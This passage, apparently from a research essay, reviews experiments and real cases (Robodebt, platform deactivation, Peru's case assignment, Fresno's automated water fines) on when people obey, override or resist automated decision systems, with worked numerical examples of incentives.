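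This result is compatible with the finding that people expect computers to convict more readily than humans. Participants in the study by English and colleagues predicted whether a judge would find someone guilty on thin evidence, whereas in Locci and Massoni's game guilt was certain and only the size of the penalty was undecided. People may prefer a human judge when they hope to escape conviction, but a machine that can't get angry when they have obviously done wrong.

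Participants rated equal penalties from the computer and the observer as about equally fair, except that they rated a mild penalty as fairer when it came from an observer who could have chosen a harsher one than when it came from the computer. Observers were generally reluctant to let the computer decide, but less so when the table left them no discretion.

The game can't show whether people obey a computer more than a human, because both were available in every version and participants chose between them only after contributing. Researchers could test this by assigning each group one punisher before anyone contributes and telling the group how often each table will apply.

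### Preferring the algorithm but liking the human's decisions

People may also prefer an algorithm when nobody has done anything wrong. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, ran an online experiment with 212 participants, most of whom earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle. The researchers paired these earners and asked each whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, one person's choice was selected at random. The human was a stranger who had nothing to gain and was told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm picked each decision at random, with probabilities that matched how often 506 people had chosen it in an earlier survey. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens from the counting task and the other had none, 76% of those surveyed had chosen not to redistribute them, so the algorithm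 made the same choice 76% of the time.

Participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected them to choose it mainly when a human might be biased. To make bias possible, they had everyone pick a favourite painting and, in some sessions, told the human which painting each person had picked. Sharing this information made no difference to participants' choices, even when the human shared their taste and might have favoured them. Willingness to take risks didn't explain their choices either.

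Participants may have been choosing many people's views over one person's. They knew the algorithm drew on a survey of several hundred people, whereas the human was a single stranger. Offering participants a human who had to apply the same survey results would show whether they wanted a machine or just a broader opinion.

Participants who had earned more than their partner from the counting task or the puzzle were more likely to choose the human, perhaps because they hoped a person would respect what they had earned. If so, their reason was sensible but their expectation was wrong, because the human decision makers shared tokens more equally than the algorithm did. Researchers could learn how common this mistake was by asking participants, before they chose, what they expected from each decision maker.

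Although most people chose the algorithm, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher on seven-point scales for both fairness and satisfaction. That gap is adjusted for the final distribution of tokens and for the algorithm's less consistent decisions. About 13% of the algorithm's decisions followed no single principle of fairness, compared with 3% of the humans'. An inconsistent decision lowered fairness ratings by about 1.4 points whether a human or the algorithm made it, so people cared far more about consistency than about who decided.

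Participants had no rule to obey and no way to resist, so the experiment measures which authority people want and how they feel about its decisions. Linking those feelings to compliance would require a later stage in which participants could, for example, hide some of their tokens at a known risk of losing them. If people hid more from the algorithm than from a human at the same risk, that would show less respect for the algorithm's authority, whichever decision maker they had said they preferred.

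### When treating a machine differently makes sense

In these experiments, people's expectations of a machine could differ from their expectations of a human in three ways that affect the sanction. They might expect it to make fewer or more errors, to be more or less lenient, and to give them less chance to contest a decision. Becker's condition can cover all three with one change. Let p be the chance that someone who breaks the rule ends up paying the fine, after any leniency or appeal, and let e be the chance that someone who obeys ends up paying it by mistake. Obeying then pays when

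(p − e)·f ≥ c

because a fine deters only to the extent that obeying makes it less likely.

The picker's detour costs her £4 and the fine for taking the short cut is £20, so p must exceed e by at least 20 percentage points. The figures below are invented. In each case, the manager or the software detects 30% of short cuts.

| Who decides | Short-cut takers who pay | Pickers who obey but still pay | Average fine avoided by obeying | Better choice |
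|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who lets half of offenders off | 15% | 0% | £3 | Short cut |
| Software that lets nobody off | 30% | 0% | £6 | Detour |
| Software that also fines by mistake | 30% | 15% | £3 | Short cut |
| The same software, with appeals that reverse most mistakes | 30% | 5% | £5 | Detour |

The last row shows that a chance to appeal can give people more reason to obey a machine's rules, as long as appeals mostly help those who did nothing wrong. If workers could also get deserved fines overturned, appeals would give them less reason to obey.

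Researchers therefore need to know what people believe about p and e before they can treat a source effect as evidence of deference or defiance. Of the experiments here, only Protte and Mir Djawadi's measured obedience when people knew the odds of punishment and those odds were the same under a human and a machine. In those groups, the source effect almost vanished. This is some evidence that beliefs about punishment cause much of the difference when the odds are hidden, but 89 students are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the source itself.

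Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people consider AI judges less fair than human ones, but the gap narrows when the AI judge holds a hearing or gives decisions that people can understand. A hearing could change the outcome, but it could also make people feel respected even when they lose.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Human review removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human barely looked at the case, though among Black liberals it removed only part of the gap. A manager who approves the software's deductions without reading them might therefore make them seem fairer without changing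 who gets fined.

Those participants judged decisions about other people, and it is an open question whether a token signature also makes people more obedient. An experiment could test this by publishing the same values of p and e for software that issues fines on its own and for software whose fines a manager signs without reading. If people believed the published figures and still obeyed more when the manager signed, they would be responding to the human signature rather than the expected fine.

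## Experiments in which people are punished for overriding an AI

An AI that can't punish anyone can still make people fear punishment if a manager or a court penalizes them for departing from its advice. Suppose an AI recommends an option to a worker, who makes the decision, and the system records both. Later her manager, who doesn't know everything she knew at the time, compares the two. The manager has little reason to question her if they match, but if they differ, she has to justify her choice and may lose part of her bonus if she can't. Once she expects this, she may follow the recommendation even when she thinks it is wrong.

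The manager imposes the punishment, but the AI's recommendation determines which choice leads to it. The AI therefore gains real authority over the worker, although its formal role is only to advise. This works only if the manager sees the recommendation and so knows when the worker has overridden it.

### Smaller bonuses for overriding

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, studied how people are punished for overriding an AI in a laboratory experiment announced in January 2025. According to a press release on ResponseSource, decision makers received an AI's recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then paid them a bonus. In some cases the managers could see all the recommendations, and in others only one or none.

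Managers paid smaller bonuses to decision makers who overrode the AI, even when the override led to a better decision. Decision makers responded by following the AI even when they had reason to think it was wrong, and the quality of their decisions fell.

This is the most direct evidence that fear of a human manager can make people obey an AI. But the press release doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the bonus cuts, so the strength of the incentive is unclear. It also doesn't separate the results by what managers could see. Decision makers whose managers saw no recommendations had no reason to fear a penalty for overriding, so if they followed the AI just as often, trust or a wish to save effort would explain it better than fear.

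The managers may have had some reason to penalize overrides. A manager who sees an override turn out well can't easily tell whether the worker was skilful or lucky. If the AI is usually more accurate than the staff, an override is on average a bad sign. The blog post *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* reports that managers in the study were especially likely to penalize overrides that ended badly.

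### When following the AI pays

An invented example shows how large a penalty has to be. A planner at the picker's warehouse chooses between two suppliers for each urgent order, and software recommends one. The right choice earns the firm £100 and the planner a £10 bonus, while the wrong one earns them nothing. When she and the software disagree about fresh food, she is right 70% of the time, because she knows the local farms, and the software is right the other 30%. Her manager deducts a fixed amount from her bonus each time she overrides the software, whatever the result.

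| Deduction for overriding | Her average bonus if she overrides | Her average bonus if she follows | Her better choice | Firm's average earnings from that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £7 | £3 | Override | £70 |
| £3 | £4 | £3 | Override | £70 |
| £5 | £2 | £3 | Follow | £30 |

If h is her chance of being right when they disagree, b is the bonus and d is the deduction, following the software pays when

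d > (2h − 1)·b

which here means any deduction above £4. With a £5 deduction, she gains £1 on average by following the software and the firm loses £40. She therefore isn't over-complying, even though the firm is worse off.

Deducting money only for overrides that go wrong would do less damage. The planner would pay the deduction in 30% of cases, so it would have to exceed £13.33 to stop her from overriding. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models such a penalty. A decision maker chooses between a safe and a risky option, and suffers an extra loss if he takes the risk against the algorithm's advice and the outcome is bad. For example, a judge may hesitate to release a defendant whom the algorithm recommends jailing. The model predicts that people will follow the algorithm too closely. The paper recommends making the algorithm's advice less cautious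 and withholding it when the algorithm is least certain.

Discouraging overrides can also help, since many overrides are mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. Suppose the warehouse has ten planners who each disagree with the software once. In such disagreements, nine of them are right 40% of the time and one is right 80% of the time. On average, the firm earns £440 if all ten override the software, £560 if none do, and £620 if only the best planner does.

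A moderate penalty could produce that last result if confidence reflects skill. If the nine weaker planners believe they are right 70% of the time, a £5 deduction will stop them from overriding, but it won't stop the tenth, who would give up only if the deduction exceeded £6. If the weaker planners are as confident as the best one, no single deduction can stop them without stopping the best one too.

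### Punishment for ignoring AI and human advice

Managers might punish people just as much for ignoring a human expert, but the Kremer experiment, as reported, had no human adviser. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) compared AI and human advice in a different setting. Sixty people first chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while a carbon-offset charity received 40. Before choosing, some read advice from GPT-4 or another person that recommended the selfish or the generous option.

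A separate group of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They knew what the advice recommended and whether a human or an AI had written it, but didn't read the advice itself. Each had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing a decision maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

For the same selfish choice, evaluators spent an average of 5.4 points when there was no advice, 4.3 when the advice was selfish and 6.1 when it was generous. The source of the advice made almost no difference. After selfish advice, evaluators spent 4.35 points if a human had written it and 4.33 if GPT-4 had. After generous advice, the figures were 6.21 and 6.03, and the data rule out a gap much larger than half a point.

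Evaluators spent about half a point more on punishing people who had given to charity against selfish advice than on punishing those who had followed generous advice. This hints that people dislike defiance in itself, even when the defiant choice is kinder. But each evaluator judged all ten combinations of choice and advice, and some may have varied their punishments because the advice kept changing. Showing each evaluator only one combination would test this.

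The punishments were too small to change which choice earned the most points. Someone who kept everything despite advice to be generous ended up with about 82 points on average, compared with about 55 for someone who followed the advice. The advice affected how much people were punished, but not enough to give a selfish person a reason to follow it.

Leib and colleagues also asked evaluators to divide responsibility between the decision maker and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (all the decision maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). For people who had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 with a human adviser and 35.7 with GPT-4. People who follow an AI may therefore be held slightly more responsible than people who follow a human, though this analysis was exploratory and there was no matching difference in punishment. A laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) suggested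 that people shed guilt more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than to another person. Letting a machine decide may therefore reduce people's own guilt more than it reduces the blame they receive from others.

These results suggest that other people enforce an AI's advice about as strongly as a human's. But the evaluators were strangers judging a moral choice, and neither adviser had special expertise. A manager whose firm bought an AI for its accuracy might be much harsher on staff who ignore it than on staff who ignore a colleague. Repeating the Kremer experiment with a human adviser who was right as often as the AI would test this.

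### Doctors who disagree with an AI

For a doctor, the punishment could be a malpractice judgment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreeing with an AI makes a doctor look less reasonable. The experiment, run in 2023 and 2024, repeated one from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and added German participants. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American malpractice cases usually go to lay juries, so the researchers included both countries.

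Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, the doctor accepted or rejected its advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants imagined being jurors, or medical experts if they were doctors themselves. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

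A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose gave a nonstandard one, and so went against both the AI's advice and normal practice. The table groups the ratings by the dose the patient received to isolate the effect of the AI.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
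| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Among US adults, the AI's disagreement lowered the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor chose. German doctors rated a nonstandard dose 0.76 points lower when the AI had advised against it, but its advice made no clear difference to their rating of a standard dose. Among German adults, the AI's advice made a clear difference only for the standard dose.

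A doctor who wants to give a nonstandard dose therefore risks the most by contradicting an AI that recommends the standard one. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice were about equally acceptable in all three groups, because a doctor who rejected it could still defend the decision as normal practice.

The experiment is large and confirms an earlier result, but it measured ratings rather than verdicts. Even the lowest average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so disagreeing with the AI didn't make the doctor look clearly unreasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of the US adults who took part, for failing attention checks or not finishing. The experiment also didn't include a human adviser, so participants might have reacted the same way to a doctor who ignored a senior colleague.

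The patient was always harmed in the story, whereas real doctors can also reduce their legal risk by harming fewer patients. In an invented example, a doctor's patients might be harmed in 10% of cases when she follows an AI and 6% when she overrides it. If a court would hold her liable in 30% of the cases where she followed the AI and harm resulted, and 60% of those where she overrode it, her risk of liability is 3% per patient if she follows the AI and 3.6% if she overrides it. Following the AI slightly lowers her legal risk but harms four more patients in every hundred.

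Research on radiologists has found similar results. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Jurors may judge a radiologist more harshly for missing something an AI flagged than for missing it without using AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had made the same mistake. Jurors were also more lenient when they learned the AI's error rate, perhaps because it reminded them that the AI's warnings are sometimes false.

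Juries see cases in which a radiologist overrode an AI and was wrong, but almost never those in which an override spared a patient unnecessary treatment, because a patient who comes to no harm has no reason to sue.

### Penalties for relying on AI

Fear of blame can also make people follow AI too little. All ten doctors interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about doctors relying on AI uncritically, which could amount to negligence. One also worried about the legal effect of recording whether a doctor had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation.

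*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers on an online labour platform expected human resources managers to mark them down for using AI recommendations, so they used the recommendations less. When some of these workers later evaluated others, they also marked people down for using AI. Adopting three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's score more than giving one wrong answer did.

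*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) offers a possible explanation. In its model, only a highly skilled worker has good reason to override an algorithm, so overriding makes a worker look skilled. Workers therefore override the algorithm more often than is good for the firm, including when the algorithm is more accurate than they are, though doing so may help their careers.

Whether evaluators penalize workers for overriding an AI or for agreeing with it probably depends on the evaluators' goals. Someone choosing whom to hire wants evidence of the worker's own ability, and a worker who always agrees with the AI provides little. A manager responsible for today's results may care more about avoiding a mistake that the AI had warned against. A planner could therefore risk part of this month's bonus by overriding the software, or risk next year's promotion by always following it.

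### Paying for good decisions

If the manager stopped deducting money for overrides but kept the £10 bonus for right choices, the planner would override whenever she thought she was more likely than the software to be right. Her interests would then match the firm's, as long as she judged her own accuracy well.

Effort complicates this, because working out an answer takes more time than accepting one. In a model by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, the AI is right with probability A, the person would be right with probability H, and thinking costs her an amount λ. With a reward γ for a right answer and a penalty β for a wrong one, she accepts the AI's answer when

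A ≥ H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a participant earns 6p for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and finds the effort of thinking as bad as losing 1p. She should then accept the answer of an AI that is right 60% of the time, even if she would be right 75% of the time herself. Paying her a further 1.3p for each right answer she worked out herself would cancel this effect.

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or tried to identify the image themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. The other two earned 3p, plus a bonus when they identified an image correctly themselves. One of these groups could earn the bonus on every image, and the other only on images where the AI was unsure.

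| Bonus for own correct answers | Accepted the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct where people usually beat the AI | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| On every image | 13% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Only where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but the bonus on every image was easy to exploit. Participants often chose to identify an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer, which earned them the bonus if that answer was right. The targeted bonus did better, especially on the images where human judgement was most useful.

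The evidence that the targeted bonus improved decisions is weaker than the evidence that it changed behaviour. Holstein and colleagues report that the overall gain in accuracy was statistically significant, but it was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people could not distinguish from chance. Participants with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of answers gives about 15.4 correct answers each, compared with 16.3 for those with no bonus. The extra thought would be worthwhile when diagnosing cancer, but perhaps not when sorting parcels.

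Managers also need a way to tell good decisions from lucky ones. The planner could record her own choice before she sees the software's, and her manager could review their disagreements in batches. If she is right 70% of the time, she will be right in about 14 of 20 disagreements, and someone guessing would do that well only about 6% of the time. The manager could then let her override the software freely on fresh food and ask her to follow it on products where her record is worse. Recording her choice first matters most if she has been following the software out of fear, because without that record the firm would have no evidence of when she knew better.

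## Deployed systems that impose penalties

Most laboratory participants risked a few dollars and faced no lasting consequences. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to demand thousands of dollars at a time from people who had received welfare benefits, and it often took the money without waiting for them to pay. Systems like this show how people respond when refusing would cost them a lot of money, but researchers can rarely compare them with a human decision maker who had the same powers and used them in the same way.

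### How Robodebt produced debts

In Australia, a person's entitlement to benefits depended on their income in each fortnight. Recipients reported that income themselves, while the tax office had only the total that each employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The government's software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported, according to the overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reproduced at length in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

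A hypothetical example shows how averaging income can create a false debt. A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and lives on benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, earning nothing. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year without giving the months she worked. The software spreads this over 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$500 in every fortnight for which she truthfully reported zero. If an income of A$500 would have cut her benefit by A$200, the software calculates an overpayment of A$2,600. A 10% penalty raises the demand to A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

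Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details before raising a debt. Robodebt's designers planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years and left the checking to recipients. Anyone who couldn't explain the discrepancy got a debt based on averaged income.

Explaining it could mean finding payslips from five years before, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months and some employers had closed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand the payslips itself. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to push people online, and its debt notices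 didn't explain how the debt was calculated.

The letters told people "You need to tell us" but cited no law requiring an answer. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging alone. The department had control over people's money (real authority) without the legal right it appeared to have (formal authority). Recipients had little chance of noticing this, since even the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017, reported that the system's rules reflected the law.

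In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had a debt based on averaging, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with. Some had moved house or stopped checking their government inbox. Others logged on and confirmed the employer's annual figure because it was correct, with no warning that the software would then average it.

The pilots are close to a human-run version of the online system, because staff ran them by hand but still relied on the tax data when nobody replied. Assuming everyone who failed to make contact got an averaged debt, the share with such a debt was about 60% with staff and 76% online. But the online system crashed, rejected documents and misled people who did respond, so the difference is weak evidence about whether people take a machine less seriously than an official.

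### Who paid, and why

*Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021) reports that about 648,000 people in the later class action had received notices. The Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government later refunded almost all of this money, and in June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

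The 381,000 include people who never chose to pay, so these figures don't show a compliance rate of 88%. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) counts those who paid, those who had someone pay for them, and those from whom the government recovered the money by means such as seizing a tax refund. People couldn't refuse to give up a refund that the tax office had already handed over. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department also began automatically withholding part of current recipients' benefits if they hadn't agreed to a repayment plan within 28 days.

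Some people chose to pay, though not freely. The Commission concluded that some paid money they didn't owe because they were in no position, "practically or psychologically", to disprove the debt. RNZ (2023) reports that people took out loans, sold cars and used up savings. None of these accounts gives the number of people who did so.

Whether paying was a mistake depends on what contesting would have cost. Let D be the debt, k the cost of contesting it in time and money, s the chance of winning, and g whatever else a person stands to lose if she contests and fails. Paying costs D, and contesting costs k + (1 − s)(D + g) on average, so contesting is better when

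s·D > k + (1 − s)·g

Paying a false debt can be the recipient's best choice. For example, a person might be told she owes A$2,000, which is close to the average amount the government recovered per person. If contesting the debt would take 40 hours that she values at A$20 each, and losing would add A$1,000 in costs, she would be better off contesting only if her chance of winning were above 60%. If the debt were A$500, she would be better off paying even if she were certain to win, because the 40 hours are worth A$800 to her. A government that sends out enough small false debts can therefore collect a lot of money from people who are acting sensibly.

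Belief, fear and the cost of contesting each affect a different part of this condition.

People who believed the debt was right would have put s, their estimated chance of winning, close to zero. This was understandable, since the demand came from the government and cited the tax office. But the actual chance was good for people who took their challenge far enough. A tribunal set aside a number of debts because averaging couldn't prove them, and when one woman went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as nil rather than defend the method. These successes did almost nothing to correct other people's beliefs, because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions and the department corrected the individual cases while it continued to average everyone else's income.

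SBS's *'We're not bad people'* quotes a recipient who "did exactly what I was told". She gathered the information, the department recalculated her debt, and she borrowed money to pay it. This sounds like deference, though she may also have thought the new figure was correct. The debt may have been correct, since some recipients had been overpaid.

Besides withholding benefits, the government could take money from bank accounts and stop people with unpaid debts from leaving the country. Recipients told the Commission that the threat of a travel ban had affected how they responded. The New Daily (2023) reports that debt collectors sent one man six letters and called him 13 times about a A$17,000 debt in the weeks before he took his own life. The government later reduced the debt to zero.

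The cost of contesting, k, could be high even for people with good evidence. The New Daily (2022) describes a young woman with a A$12,000 debt who took her records to a Centrelink office. Staff told her they couldn't help and that she should just pay, and she went to a payday lender. In Victoria Legal Aid's 2019 survey of its clients, 78% had had trouble engaging with Centrelink about their debts, though people who need a lawyer have probably had more trouble than most. A recipient who won after months of phone calls writes in Women's Agenda's *Robodebt* that she could fight because she was educated and knew her rights.

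One person could easily have all three reasons, and the surviving accounts don't separate them, but changes to the process could. Showing people the calculation would mainly affect whether they believe the debt is correct, while having the department fetch the payslips would mainly affect how much effort it takes to contest it. The Commission recommended that the agency stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, which should reduce fear. If far fewer people then paid debts they thought were wrong, fear must have been a large part of why people paid them before.

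Recipients who believed they owed the debt were not necessarily deferring to a computer. Many may not have known that software had calculated it, and the software did little more than match records and divide. They were dealing with the Australian government, and it is not known whether more or fewer would have paid if an official had signed the same letter.

The people who paid without complaint are also the hardest to study, because those who still think they owed the money see nothing to report. In a hypothetical case, 5,000 people pay because they believe they owe the debt and 1,000 pay because they're frightened. If 1% of the believers and 10% of the frightened people later tell a lawyer or journalist, the public record will contain 50 accounts of belief and 100 of fear. Fear will look twice as common as belief, although it was only a fifth as common.

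Robodebt may offer an unusually good chance to study a sample that doesn't depend on who complained, because the government had to identify everyone it refunded. If its records show how it obtained each payment, researchers could exclude the people whose money it took directly and survey a random sample of those who paid it themselves. Their memories would be years old and influenced by what they have since learned about the scheme.

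Robodebt may also have changed how people behaved, because it penalised people who had reported their income correctly. This reduced the benefit of honest reporting for anyone with irregular work. It is unknown whether people reported less honestly as a result, but the Commission heard of some who refused to deal with Centrelink again even when they were entitled to payments. They gave up money to avoid another false debt, and the payments they did not claim appear as a saving in the government's accounts.

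### When the penalty is losing an account

Delivery and ride-hailing platforms can close a worker's account. This penalty is heavier than most fines, so even a small chance of it can justify burdensome precautions.

A hypothetical courier loses £3 every time he accepts a badly paid order instead of waiting for a better one. If the platform closed his account, he would earn £300 a week less for the eight weeks it would take him to find other work, a loss of £2,400. Accepting the bad order is therefore worthwhile if refusing it would raise the chance of losing his account by more than one in 800. He cannot measure a risk that small. If he accepts every order, works while ill or apologises to rude customers to protect his rating, he may be over-complying greatly or not at all, and neither he nor a researcher watching him could tell which without the platform's figures.

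This makes platform workers' habits weak evidence of deference, even when those habits hurt them. It would be stronger evidence if a courier kept accepting bad orders after the platform had credibly promised that refusals don't affect his account.

He can also resist without refusing anything, by signing up with a second platform. If losing the first account would then cost him only £50 a week for those eight weeks, the penalty falls to £400, and accepting the bad order is worthwhile only if refusing it adds at least a 0.75% risk. He can now turn down many orders he would have had to accept before. He would look less obedient in the first platform's records, although only the size of the penalty had changed.

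### An algorithm that assigned casework in Peru

Robodebt and platform deactivation involve severe penalties, but in an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, there was little or no penalty for ignoring an automated instruction. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, followed 95 legal analysts who decided whether to penalise companies for environmental offences. The analysts handled 1,405 cases in the second half of 2023.

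The agency used an algorithm to draw up a list of cases for every analyst, spreading the work evenly and giving weight to cases that were close to expiring. It then deleted the lists for a randomly chosen group of analysts and had managers assign the same cases as they saw fit. Separately, it showed the algorithm's suggested completion dates, which were not binding, for a randomly chosen set of cases.

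By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44% of the cases assigned by managers and 38% of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the analysts and cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that completion was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. Suggested dates raised timely completion by about 4 points. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the algorithm runs from a loss of about ten points to no effect, and the interval for the dates runs from no effect to a gain of about nine points.

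Analysts began the algorithm's cases about as promptly as the managers' cases, so they don't seem to have dragged their feet for a machine, as participants did when a robot supervised their file renaming. They seem to have done what the algorithm's list required, but the list was worse than the managers' assignments. Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm largely didn't. The loss was close to zero for simple cases and about 9 points larger for complex ones. Managers also had fewer people to assign work to than usual, so they may have assigned it better than they normally would.

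Unlike an assignment, which is an order, a suggested date is closer to advice. The dates still had some effect, although missing one carried no stated penalty. They may have helped analysts plan, or analysts may have taken them as a sign of what their superiors wanted. Analysts may also have prioritized the dated cases and let the others wait. If an analyst finishes one more dated case but one fewer undated case, the dates appear to work even though the agency completes no more cases overall.

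Within the same analyst's list, a date raised timely completion by about 5 points when managers had assigned the cases, but by less than 1 point when the algorithm had. Ferreira and Cermeño León interpret this as evidence that automation works better as a complement to human judgement. But the difference between those two effects could easily be chance. The same algorithm also produced the dates in both groups, so the experiment can't show whether analysts would have responded differently to a date from their manager.

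If the dates did have an effect, some of the compliance an employer sees after introducing automatic fines would have happened without the fines, as in the coins task.

### Automatic fines for watering the lawn

Fresno, California, tested automated and human enforcement of the same rule side by side, which was not done with Robodebt. Residents could water their gardens on only three nights a week in summer. Van Doren reports in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* that five part-time inspectors, the "water cops", enforced this limit. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households broke the rule at least once, and the city punished 0.4% of violations.

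Smart water meters can detect every violation at almost no cost. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2022) tested what happened when a city used them to issue fines. According to an earlier version of the study, *Enforcement and Deterrence with Certain Detection*, the researchers randomly assigned 88,905 households to 12 groups that varied in the size of the fines and in whether enforcement was automated or relied on inspectors.

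Automated enforcement raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14%. Violations fell by 17% and water use by 3%, while higher fines made little difference.

That is a modest response to a 140-fold increase in punishment. If the fine were £50, an offender with a 0.4% chance of paying would expect to lose 20p, while one who was certain to pay would lose the full £50. If households had known this and cared only about money, most should have stopped unless a green lawn was worth more than £50 a night to them. But they may not have known, since a family whose sprinklers run on a timer may not realise it is breaking the rule until a fine arrives. The Cato Institute (2023) also mentions grace periods implicit in the schedule of fines, which would have made the first violations cheaper. These households show no sign of submitting excessively to a machine that could punish them. Those who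 did obey weren't over-complying in the strict sense either, because saving water benefits other people.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of having a machine enforce the rules, because automation also changed the odds of punishment. The city could have separated the two effects by using the meters to find every violation, fining one in ten, and putting an inspector's name on half the notices and the software's on the rest.

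Complaints rose by 1,102%, and the backlash ended the programme. But punishments had risen far more steeply than complaints, so there is no sign that a household fined by the software was more likely to complain than one fined by an inspector. Residents may have disliked being fined for something that nearly everyone did and almost nobody had been fined for before, rather than being fined by software. Human inspectors who caught as many people might have been just as unpopular.

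Unlike the underpaid Minecraft players, Fresno residents could also complain to people with power over the system. The Cato Institute says that the city first suspended the fines, then weakened the watering rules, and finally brought in new rules that all but outlawed automated enforcement, which in practice meant going back to the water cops.

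## From these findings to the risk of deferring to automated systems

A warehouse picker who walks too far to protect her pay loses a few pounds. The larger worry is that thousands of people will go along with the same mistaken system and nobody will correct it. The argument has four premises:

1. Automated systems gain control over what happens to people.
2. People comply with these systems much as they comply with humans.
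3. They comply even when the system is wrong.
4. Their compliance removes the resistance that would have exposed or limited the error.

If all four hold for the same system, its mistakes could spread further and last longer than a human manager's.

### How well each premise holds

Records of deployed systems show that software controls consequences on delivery and ride-hailing platforms. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to assign tasks, set pay and fire people. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing. Roughly 15% of those surveyed had lost an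 account, at least for a time, over something they hadn't done. The companies still set the rules, but the premise that software controls consequences requires only that nobody reviews a case before the penalty takes effect.

The second premise, that people comply with machines as they do with humans, is partly wrong. In experiments, people complied equally with both in the coins task but usually complied less with the machine elsewhere. But the argument can still hold if the gap in compliance is fairly large, because software repeats its errors.

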